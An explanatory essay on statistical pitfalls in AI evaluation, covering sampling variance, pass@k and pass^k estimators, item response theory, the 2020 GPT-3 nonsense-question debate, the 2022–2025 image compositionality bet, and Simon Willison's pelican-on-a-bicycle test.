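# Choosing AI Evaluation Tasks Near the Limit of Ability, and Comparing Models Without Being Misled by Single Samples

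## What a single sample can and cannot show

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Usually, an evaluator gives a language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) a set of tasks, grades each output as right or wrong, and reports the share that were right. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many people use in this way. Developers use benchmark scores to decide whether a new model improves on the last one, customers use them to choose between products, and some developers' safety policies base precautions on them.

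Evaluators most want tasks at the capability frontier, which are those that the best current models sometimes solve and sometimes fail. Easier tasks no longer separate strong models, and much harder ones do not separate them yet. But a model's result on any one attempt at a frontier task depends partly on luck. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations still typically look at one output per question. One attempt by a model at one task is called a sample, or a run. For an agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with tools, a run includes all the steps of one attempt.

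### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At a high temperature, the software picks unlikely tokens more often. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a different pick near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different final answer.

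A model's output can still vary at temperature 0, where it always picks the likeliest token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this variation to how computers add numbers. They keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the machine works from left to right, but 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of additions. Other users' requests can therefore alter the last digits of the token probabilities, which can change the likeliest token when two are almost tied.

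Thinking Machines sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed-order software took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software finished in 26.

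Greedy decoding makes a model's output repeatable, but one output per prompt doesn't show how close the alternatives were, and the score can differ from the one the model would get in ordinary use. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, ran four open models on four benchmarks, once with greedy decoding and 50 times per question with sampling at temperature 0.7. On an instruction-following test, greedy decoding scored higher for all four models, in one case 74.5% against 71.1%. On a multi-step reasoning test, it scored lower for all four, in one case 24.8% against 29.0%. Song and colleagues found greedy decoding better on most of the tasks they tried, so the direction of the difference depends on the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against adjusting the temperature just to get steadier numbers and recommends drawing several samples per question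 instead.

### A success rate for each task

If outputs vary, the question "can the model do this task?" rarely has a yes-or-no answer. A model instead has a success rate on the task for a given prompt and settings, which is the share of attempts it would get right if it tried many times. These rates can differ greatly within one test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) estimated the chance that a single sample from Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, would pass each of three short programming problems. The chances were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. One sample of each would most likely have given one pass and two fails, without showing that the success rates on the two failed problems differed by a factor of 34.

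A single sample is even less reliable for comparing models than for assessing one. Suppose model A solves a task 60% of the time and model B solves it 50% of the time, and an evaluator runs each once. The chance that only A passes is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, and the chance that only B passes is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. In the remaining 50% of cases they tie, because both pass (30%) or both fail (20%). So the test gives no ranking half the time, and when it does give one, the ranking is wrong 40% of the time.

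More samples help, but slowly:

| Samples of each model | A looks better | Tie | B looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 59% | 16% | 25% |
| 100 | 91% | 2% | 7% |

Going from one sample of each model to ten raises the chance that B wrongly looks better, because there are fewer ties and some of the comparisons that would have tied now favor B. Even with 100 samples of each model, there is a 7% chance of ranking them in the wrong order, even though the gap between them is ten percentage points, which is large for published rankings.

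An evaluator can also spread the attempts over many tasks and run each task once. The average then becomes steadier, although it gives no reliable information about any single task. Zhang and colleagues express this as a formula. With n questions, k samples of each, a mean success rate μ, and a standard deviation σ of the success rates across questions, the variance of the benchmark score is

(μ − μ² − σ²) / (nk) + σ² / n

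The first term comes from luck within each question and shrinks as k grows. The second comes from the choice of questions, so resampling does not reduce it. For three models of about 8 billion parameters, the best and worst single passes through the 756-question reasoning test mentioned above differed by 8.2 to 8.6 points. Zhang and colleagues also report a gap of 18.6 points for one model on 1,319 school mathematics problems. That is several times what independent sampling could plausibly produce on so many questions, so something else probably went wrong in some of those runs.

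### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators summarise repeated sampling with three measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. For one task with success rate p, these measures equal p, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ.

As the number of attempts grows, the chance of at least one success and the chance that every attempt succeeds quickly diverge. A model with a 10% success rate fails ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Someone who sees only that success may think the task is solved, even though nine in ten users who tried it once would see a failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives an example of the second measure, in which an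 agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three runs in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%.

In practice p is unknown. The evaluator has n samples of a task, of which c succeeded, and must estimate from those. The natural move is to put c/n into the formulas above, but Chen and colleagues show that for pass@k this gives a biased result. Their alternative is to count groups. Out of all the ways to choose k samples from the n, find the share that contains no success, and subtract it from one:

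pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k and estimate it in the same manner, as the share of groups that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Both formulas then average over tasks, and for k = 1 both reduce to c/n. With 3 successes in 10 samples, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of samples contain no success and 3 contain two. So pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%, and pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%. Plugging in the observed success rate of 0.3 directly would give 51% and 9%.

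Pass@1 determines pass@k and pass^k for a single task but not for a benchmark, because the benchmark average hides how success rates vary across tasks. Suppose one model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. Over ten attempts, the first has a pass@10 and a pass^10 of 50% each, while the second has a pass@10 of 99.9% and a pass^10 of 0.1%.

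Real models fall between these extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 simulated office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim, and ran every task 20 times. A program checked whether each run left the company's records in the right state. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.5% and a pass^20 of 47.5%. Kimi-K3 was only nine points behind on pass@1, at 57.4%, but thirty points behind on pass^20, at 17.6%. The small open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, 52% on an average run, and 11% every time. It therefore sometimes solved and sometimes failed about 78% of the tasks, and a single run on any of those could have gone either way. Three runs are enough to reveal this inconsistency. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use, the top-scoring model had a pass@3 of 87.6% and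 a pass^3 of 58.8%.

Which measure matters depends on the use. If a program can easily check the output, as unit tests check code, then one success among many attempts is useful. Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. But a customer whose booking an agent has wrongly cancelled gets no benefit from other attempts that would have gone well. The best settings also depend on the measure. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100, since varied attempts help when only one has to succeed.

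### Why the most informative tasks are also the noisiest

A task that every model solves, or that none does, cannot rank them. Item response theory, a branch of educational testing, gives this a precise form, and Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply it to language models. They model the chance that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b as

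p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The question's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The curve is S-shaped, almost flat near 0% and 100% and steepest where ability equals difficulty, which is where p = 50%.

This seems to lead to a contradiction. A single pass-or-fail result has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. So the tasks in the middle are the ones where one sample is least reliable. How can they also be the most useful? The resolution is that the slope of the curve is a × p(1 − p), so the signal peaks in the same place as the noise, and peaks more sharply. Dividing the square of the slope by the variance gives a quantity called Fisher information, which measures how much one result narrows down the model's ability:

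a² × p(1 − p)

It reaches its maximum, a²/4, at a success rate of exactly 50%.

For example, suppose a better model's odds of success are 1.5 times a weaker model's on every task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The table shows how many samples of each model are needed for the expected gap between their scores to equal two standard errors. A standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited testing would give.

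| Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points | Samples of each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 1.0 | about 2,060 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | about 200 |
| 98% | 98.7% | 0.7 | about 3,040 |

The tasks in the middle need about a tenth as many samples, or fewer. But 200 is still a long way from one.

Hofmann and colleagues use the formula to pick questions. They fitted the curves to the results of 102 earlier models, then gave each model under test whichever remaining question carried the most information about it. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, this ranked models more accurately and with less fluctuation than fifty times as many random questions did. In a simulated training run, the most informative questions shifted from very easy at the start to very hard at the end, so no fixed set suits every model. The formula also explains why benchmarks become less useful over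 time. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that on two safety benchmarks, models already answer most questions safely nearly every time. A benchmark is called saturated when models solve nearly all its tasks and it no longer separates strong models.

A predicted 50% on any such fitted curve is ambiguous when, as in the work of Hofmann and colleagues, there is only one recorded result per model and question. It can mean that the model passes half of its attempts at a question, or that it reliably passes half of the questions at that level and reliably fails the rest. Sampling each question repeatedly distinguishes the two cases. A single sample misleads about an individual question only in the first case.

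### The nonsense questions of 2020

Success and failure are no longer symmetric evidence when the claim is about whether a model has an ability at all. An episode from the first weeks of public experiments with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, shows why. GPT-3 was not trained as a chat assistant. It continued whatever text it received, so the prompt had to establish what kind of text the user wanted.

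*Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), by the software engineer Kevin Lacker, reports that GPT-3 answered ordinary questions well but also gave straight answers to absurd ones. It answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker used OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, which consisted of five factual questions with correct replies. He warned that GPT-3's behaviour could change drastically with the prompt and that his contained no example of a nonsense question, so these answers alone do not show that GPT-3 could not tell sense from nonsense.

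Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then added an opening line and two examples to the prompt. The line described a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 began to reject the absurd questions. Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, tested a longer version of this prompt at temperature 0. The model flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones.

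Sabeti also looked at the probabilities behind the answers. With Cammarata's prompt and the question about bonks in a quoit, the token that began "yo be real" had a probability of 36%. The runner-up, at 17.5%, led to the answer that a quoit has two bonks. The model would reject this question almost every time at temperature 0, but with unmodified sampling it would begin a rejection only about a third of the time. Readers could not infer these probabilities from the recorded answer, which was a single "yo be real".

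Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who experimented with GPT-3 at length, argued that sampling can prove that a model knows something but not that it doesn't. A failure may come from a badly written prompt, too few examples or poor sampling settings. Proving that a model can't do a task would require ruling out every prompt, and no one can try them all. Searching for a prompt, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance is now called elicitation.

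The principle is logically sound, but a success shows an ability only if the model could hardly have succeeded without it. Answering a nonsense question with "Yo be real" does not meet this condition on its own, because a model that gave this reply to everything would catch every nonsense question. To show that it can tell nonsense from sensible questions, GPT-3 must also accept the sensible ones, and its results there were weaker. Sabeti's 29 out of 36 includes a question about hard drives that GPT-3 at first rejected. It accepted the question only after he noticed that every example beginning with "How" in his prompt was nonsense and added two sensible ones. He also left out of the 36 eight sensible questions that he wrote to resemble his nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six of those, including "Where do people learn to play piano?"

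The dispute returned in 2022, after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used similar absurd questions in *The Economist* to argue that GPT-3 was hollow beneath its fluent surface. In reply, a user called rictic posted *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* on the forum LessWrong, with a new prompt that told the model to answer "yo be real" to nonsense and to give real answers to questions about things that had happened. Willison also recorded the prompt's wording in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*.

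The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that the model was separating familiar questions from unusual ones, and would treat odd but meaningful questions as nonsense. Davis (2022) tested this with a modified prompt that included three examples and allowed a third answer, "I don't know". GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and again when he asked whether any Dutch landscape painting hangs within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Of the questions it did answer, it got five right and two wrong. Davis reported every question he ran with this prompt. He judged that the model did better than chance but was not reliable, and he called the sample very small.

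In the discussion below rictic's post, a commenter reported that GPT-3 had dismissed a question about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents as nonsense, replying "yo be real". Gwern drew several more samples of the same question and got three different pairs of names and another "yo be real", so the single rejection showed little about whether the limit lay in the model or the prompt. A setting that generated 20 candidate answers and kept the most likely one improved the answers to most of the commenter's other questions, but the model then rejected a sensible question about fitting elephants into a Tesla that it had earlier answered correctly.

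Another commenter raised what seems the best objection to defending the model with new prompts. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a reader needs strong evidence before treating a question as nonsense. A prompt that announces nonsense in advance supplies much of that evidence, and the model might get the rest from crude cues, such as words from unrelated subjects in one sentence. On this view, the new prompts established an ability, but an easier one than Hofstadter had in mind. By December 2022, commenters reported that ChatGPT could do the harder version too, handling his examples with no special prompt.

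### What repeated failure establishes

Even when a model fails every attempt, the failures are evidence that can put an upper bound on its success rate. If a model's success rate is p, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For ten failures, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so a model with a higher success rate would fail all ten attempts less than 5% of the time.

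If a model fails its only attempt at a task, its success rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. After 100 straight failures, that upper bound falls to about 3%, and it takes 299 to bring it below 1%. For large n, the bound after n straight failures is about 3/n. If the model instead passes its only attempt, its success rate could be as low as 5% at the same confidence level. One pass is therefore weak evidence that a model does a task dependably, and one failure is weak evidence that it can't do the task at all.

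Even a low bound applies only to the prompt and settings used in the test. If someone had asked GPT-3 about bonks and quoits a thousand times with the default prompt and got only absurd answers, the bound would have been 0.3%, but adding two lines to the prompt would still have overturned the conclusion about what the model could do. For agents, the settings include the machine they run on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on one coding benchmark differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the least and the most computing resources.

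A model may also fail because the task is faulty. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task. Zhang and colleagues examined 18 school mathematics problems that a strong model answered consistently but got right at most a tenth of the time. Eight had a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording. When building τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran each of their retail tasks more than 40 times and checked all those with a low or zero success rate for faults.

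An evaluator who wants to report that a model lacks an ability therefore needs to draw more samples and work on elicitation. More samples lower the upper bound on the model's success rate in one setup, and the number required can be calculated in advance. Elicitation reduces the risk of missing another setup in which the model would have succeeded, but no formula shows how much is enough. This is a problem for any safety policy that requires a developer to rule out an ability.

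## The image-composition bet of 2022 to 2025

The arguments over GPT-3's nonsense answers dragged on partly because nobody had said beforehand what would settle them. In June 2022 a similar argument began about AI-generated images, and this time the two sides agreed on a test, with a deadline, a pass mark and $100 at stake.

OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions. Models of this kind typically start from random noise, so every picture is a new sample. DALL-E 2 often made impressive pictures, but it mixed up which parts belonged together. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked it for a stained glass window of a woman with a raven on her shoulder, and one result was half human and half raven. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, which roughly means combining parts correctly into a whole.

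### Does composition need a new kind of AI?

Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these mistakes, perhaps within months. A commenter called Vitor thought they reflected a basic limitation, that such systems had no internal model of the world. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," he wrote, meaning that it would take something like human-level general intelligence, and he offered to bet on it.

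In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on some easy questions that GPT-2 or the first GPT-3 had got wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, had published the questions and concluded that such systems did not really understand anything. The newer model got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 failures right, depending on how strictly Alexander graded, and he gave it 4.5 out of six on the GPT-3 failures. He expected image models to follow the same pattern, with larger models of the same kind fixing failures that supposedly required a different kind.

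This record probably overstates the progress somewhat. Marcus had picked the questions because a model failed them, and a model that gets each question right half the time will get about half of its failures right on a second try without having improved. Alexander did not rerun the old models, so he could not separate improvement from luck. Still, luck is unlikely to explain most of the change from answers like GPT-2's count of 24 cookies on four plates with one cookie each.

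### The five prompts and the rules

The terms, which Alexander reprinted in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), named five scenes, each in its own style:

- stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth
- oil painting: a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
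- 3D render: an astronaut in space, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art: a farmer with a red basketball, inside a cathedral

Most of these prompts put something where it doesn't usually go. Lipstick is usually worn by people, so a model that goes by what is typical will put it on the astronaut instead of the fox, as DALL-E 2 did.

On June 1, 2025, Alexander would choose the best image model either side could access, and they would generate ten images for each prompt. A prompt counted as passed if at least one of the ten was correct "in every particular". Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts passed. If the two disagreed about an image, Gwern would decide.

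Passing a prompt under these rules is a matter of pass@10, which makes the test much easier than it sounds. If each image has a 10% chance of being right, a model passes any one prompt 65.1% of the time, and the chance of passing at least three prompts of five is then

10 × 0.651³ × 0.349² + 5 × 0.651⁴ × 0.349 + 0.651⁵ ≈ 77%

With one image per prompt, the same model would win less than 1% of the time.

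| Chance that one image is right | Chance of passing a prompt in ten images | Chance of winning, ten images per prompt | Chance of winning, one image per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 50% |

A model has an even chance of winning once 6.7% of its images are right. With one image per prompt, it would need 50%.

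Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, complained that this rule unfairly favored the models, since no school pupil gets ten tries at every exam question. Vitor came to agree soon after making the bet, but he did not try to back out. The rule does have some merit. Vitor doubted that such systems could combine objects properly at all, and a picture that is right in every detail is hard to produce by accident, so one success in ten is real evidence against his view, though poor evidence that a model can do this dependably.

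### Five rounds of judging

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | ten raters at Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | five raters at Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, then Gwern |

Alexander first declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen got the cat, llama and basketball prompts right. He credited Parti, another Google model, with two prompts and Stable Diffusion with none. Parti got a third prompt right in its eleventh image, one past the limit of ten. That limit was arbitrary, but without some limit he could have kept generating images until Parti won.

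Trying several models also raises the odds of winning. If four models each get 5% of their images right, each has a 32% chance of winning, but the chance that at least one wins is 79%. Marcus also objected that Alexander had reported the best of several results without correcting for the number of models he tried. The terms let Alexander choose the model but left open whether he had to choose before seeing the pictures.

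Google did not let Imagen draw people, so Alexander asked for robots. Readers disputed the result, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had ten raters judge the images. Only the cat clearly passed, with nine of the ten accepting the best picture. They split five to five on the llama, because some saw a globe where the bell should have been. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most basketballs were closer to orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

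Surge also asked people to guess the prompt from the picture alone. In the sample of guesses it published, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail, and several people described the fox as standing on the astronaut's hand instead of being held. Someone who already knows the prompt can easily miss such things. In another comparison, 20 raters who didn't know which model had made each picture preferred DALL-E 2's on two of the five prompts, even though Alexander had given DALL-E 2 a score of 0 and the other model a 3.

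In January 2024 Surge AI graded ten new images per prompt from each of two models. All 50 Midjourney images failed. DALL-E 3 got the cat prompt right in nine of ten images and the farmer prompt right in two, but never got the other three prompts right. Two of its fox images came close. In one, the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but the red on its mouth could have been a tongue or a cherry. If the raters had accepted either image, Alexander would have won the bet seventeen months early.

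Forecasters had mostly expected Edwin Chen to grant the win during 2023. Alexander reports that prediction market users put the chance at 62%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community forecast for *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90%, from 85 forecasters.

DALL-E 3 got 11 of 50 images right, or 22%. With that success rate on every prompt, it would have won more than 99% of the time, but nine of the eleven correct images were for the cat prompt. Requiring success on three different prompts kept one easy prompt from deciding the result. Luck may still have mattered on the fox prompt, where all ten images failed. Suppose DALL-E 3 had a 5% chance of drawing the fox correctly and no chance with the llama or the raven. It would then fail all ten fox attempts 60% of the time, yet it would win about 36% of fresh runs of the whole test.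 The official verdict may therefore have depended on one set of ten images, as well as on how strictly the raters read "holding".

By December 2024 a user had posted images from Imagen 3, only about four per prompt, and counted four passes. Alexander counted three, because he saw no lipstick on the fox. He couldn't reach Edwin Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run.

On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the prompts through GPT-4o, and all five came out right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to count the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Vitor conceded but objected to how Alexander had handled the bet. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander accepted the criticism and apologised for changing the terms to suit the models and for announcing victory without consulting Vitor.

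### What five prompts can establish

Nobody serious disputed the final result, and the argument turned to what it meant. Marcus had objected in 2022 that five items are far too few, and that three right out of five is no more informative than a short run of coin flips. He preferred Winoground, a test with 1,600 items. It requires a model to match two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". People scored about 90% on it, and none of the models tested did much better than chance.

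The comparison with coins is a little unfair, because a coin lands heads half the time and a random picture almost never shows a fox in lipstick. Chance is a useful baseline when a model picks from a few options, as in Winoground, but much less so when it has to draw the whole scene. But Marcus is right about the sample of prompts. Even if the five had been chosen at random from all prompts of their kind, passing all five on the first try would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 55% on the rest. Passing three would be compatible with a rate as low as 19%. Alexander replied at the time that he had claimed only "some evidence", and granted that Marcus made some useful points about how sure to be after five examples.

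In July 2025, however, Alexander opened his victory post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that the win showed such mastery. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a company could have trained on made-up examples like them. Marcus also asked GPT-4o for five characters in a row on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. On the first try, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

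Alexander answered the charge about training data by pointing out that GPT-4o succeeds on other prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus's own post supports him, reporting that the model correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. Memorising the prompts therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, although a few new examples can't show how much it helped.

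The two men largely agreed about the facts on harder prompts. Alexander had ended his post with a prompt that GPT-4o couldn't get quite right. It asked for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, while a raven with a key in its mouth sat on its shoulder. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected the problem to go away when models could plan a picture, draw part of it and check it against the prompt. Marcus saw a limitation of the whole approach, predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and offered a bet on it.

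Failures on long prompts don't show which of these views is right, because adding enough details will eventually produce failures whether the model lacks an ability or has it and occasionally slips. A model that gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will draw a scene with three details correctly 86% of the time, but one with ten details only 60% of the time. Marcus's four failures on the stage prompt are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 53% on that prompt.

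Rerunning a fixed list of prompts on each new model gives better evidence of the trend. Ernest Davis (2024), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, gave ChatGPT 17 prompts from 2022 about odd objects and body parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. He allowed three tries at each prompt and described the mistake after every wrong picture, so the later tries were corrections, not independent samples. Eleven prompts failed, including the rabbit, which still had two ears after both corrections. When Davis repeated the test in July 2025, four prompts failed, all from the original eleven, and the rabbit had four ears on the first try.

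Seven prompts had gone from fail to pass, and none from pass to fail. If nothing had improved and each change was equally likely to go in either direction, the chance that all seven would be improvements is 1 in 128. Davis was the only judge, and his prompts were public too, but this is better evidence of progress than a comparison of two separate sets of pictures. The remaining failures involved parts that have to work together. An airplane that should have had eagle's wings instead of its own had both, and the chain on a bicycle without wheels was wrong every time. Davis also added one new prompt, for a bicycle with both pedals visible, and it failed all three times.

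### Image models in 2026

Image models still make the same kinds of mistake, but on longer prompts. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (November 2026) reports that even strong generators leave out objects, attach attributes to the wrong object, miscount and confuse positions. *SANEval* (2026) tested how well models from 2025 gave objects the right colours. Google's Nano Banana scored 0.67 when the prompt named one object and 0.39 when it named more than ten, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 fell from 0.62 to 0.45.

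*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) had a language model rate about 7,000 descriptions of photographs for difficulty, then tested four image models on the 48 hardest. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3, and both lost points mainly for wrong counts and distorted shapes. The other two scored around 65. The scoring gave partial credit, and a picture of a car-shaped mailbox that didn't look like a car still earned 50. A score of 84.8 therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the pictures would have passed under the rules of the bet. Each model drew each scene only once, which is too few samples to rank the top two.

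Grading is also still a problem, even with software in place of paid raters. The judging model gave that same mailbox full marks because the sign read exactly "1118 PRINTERY RD." and then took points off for garbled or illegible characters on it. *EPIC* (2026) describes rechecking 227 pictures that the automatic checker of GenEval, an older composition test, had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct.

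GenEval is now close to saturated. Its successor, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts, 100 for each number of elements from three to ten (*UniEvo-VL*, 2026). The scenes in the bet would sit toward the lower end of that range. *CAST* (2026) found that one open model, FLUX.2-dev, already averaged 95% or more on 150 of the 800. To get prompts that could still distinguish models, *CAST* generated 64 pictures for each prompt and kept the 100 prompts whose scores varied most from picture to picture, which were those the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. It then took the 50 of these with the lowest average scores.

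### Choosing a task that one side doubts

In June 2022, Marcus also offered a bet that he and Davis could still find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. Alexander turned this down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed too. A task on which both sides predict the same result can't show which of them is wrong. Composition was a better choice because Vitor took failure at it as the sign of a missing ability, while Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix that failure.

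The five prompts were still only a stand-in for the disagreement. Vitor had doubted that anyone would "truly" solve the problem, but as few as three correct pictures out of 50 could win the bet. The rules also allowed any model design, so the win can't show that making models larger was enough. The result depended heavily on the deadline, too. DALL-E 3 had passed only two prompts at the last grading before June 2024, so Vitor would probably have won a two-year bet.

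Fixing the prompts, the number of tries and the pass mark in advance still made it possible to correct Alexander in 2022. He had announced a win to a large audience, and Surge could check the pictures against wording he had written himself. The disputes arose because he and Vitor hadn't said how many raters had to accept a picture, whether a robot could stand in for a farmer, or how red a red basketball had to be. The prompt with the top hat can also be read as putting the hat on the man. A few trial gradings of DALL-E 2's pictures would have revealed most of these problems before any money was at stake. Sealed prompts of the same kind, opened only on the last day, would have dealt with the worry about training data.

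Alexander later opened a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether Marcus will still be able to get chatbots to make egregious errors in 2028. It resolves as yes if Marcus, or someone in his role, can find three very obvious questions that an average teenager could answer but a leading chatbot fails at least half the time. A single embarrassing answer is not enough, and bizarre tricks don't count. But the terms don't specify how many times to ask each question. If someone asks only four times, a question with a true failure rate of 30% has about a 35% chance of appearing to fail at least half the time.

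## A pelican on a bicycle, drawn once by each model

The software developer and blogger Simon Willison runs one of the best-known informal tests of language models. He began it in October 2024, when he gave 16 models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" and posted the results, and he has repeated it with nearly every major model since. The test allows each model one picture for one prompt, whereas the bet allowed an image model ten pictures for each of five prompts.

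An SVG is a picture written as code, which lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours for a browser to draw. Willison (2024) wrote in *Pelicans on a bicycle* that he chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no SVG files of pelicans on bicycles had got into the training data. In a June 2025 conference talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, he explained why the task is hard but not hopeless. Text models shouldn't be able to draw at all, but they can write code. Most people can't remember how the parts of a bicycle frame fit together, pelicans are difficult to draw, and a pelican is the wrong shape to ride a bicycle.

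For a while this put the task near the limit of what models could do. An early picture from Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the bicycle as two circles joined by a triangle and the bird's body as a grey oval. By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had drawn a pelican in a sailor cap on a beach promenade, with a fish in its bicycle basket. Willison (2026) still calls the benchmark "deeply unscientific".

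### Five hundred judgments of thirty pictures

By the time of the talk, Willison had about 30 pictures and wanted to know which was best. He wrote a program that showed two of them side by side to GPT-4.1 Mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and asked it to pick the better one and give a reason. He ran 500 matchups, which cost 18 cents in total, and used the results to calculate Elo ratings. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the winner of a match takes points from the loser, and takes more for beating a stronger opponent.

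*What Pelicans on Bicycles Reveal About LLM Progress*, a summary of the talk published by the conference organiser, AI Engineer, warns that the ranking depends on the task, the judge and the choice of matchups. It also depends on which picture each model happened to produce. Readers often object that Willison compares systems whose output varies randomly using only one drawing from each. One reader said the same under todsacerdoti's forum post of *Agentic pelican on a bicycle*, a variant of the test for agents, arguing that without many trials per model the style of each result could be somewhat random.

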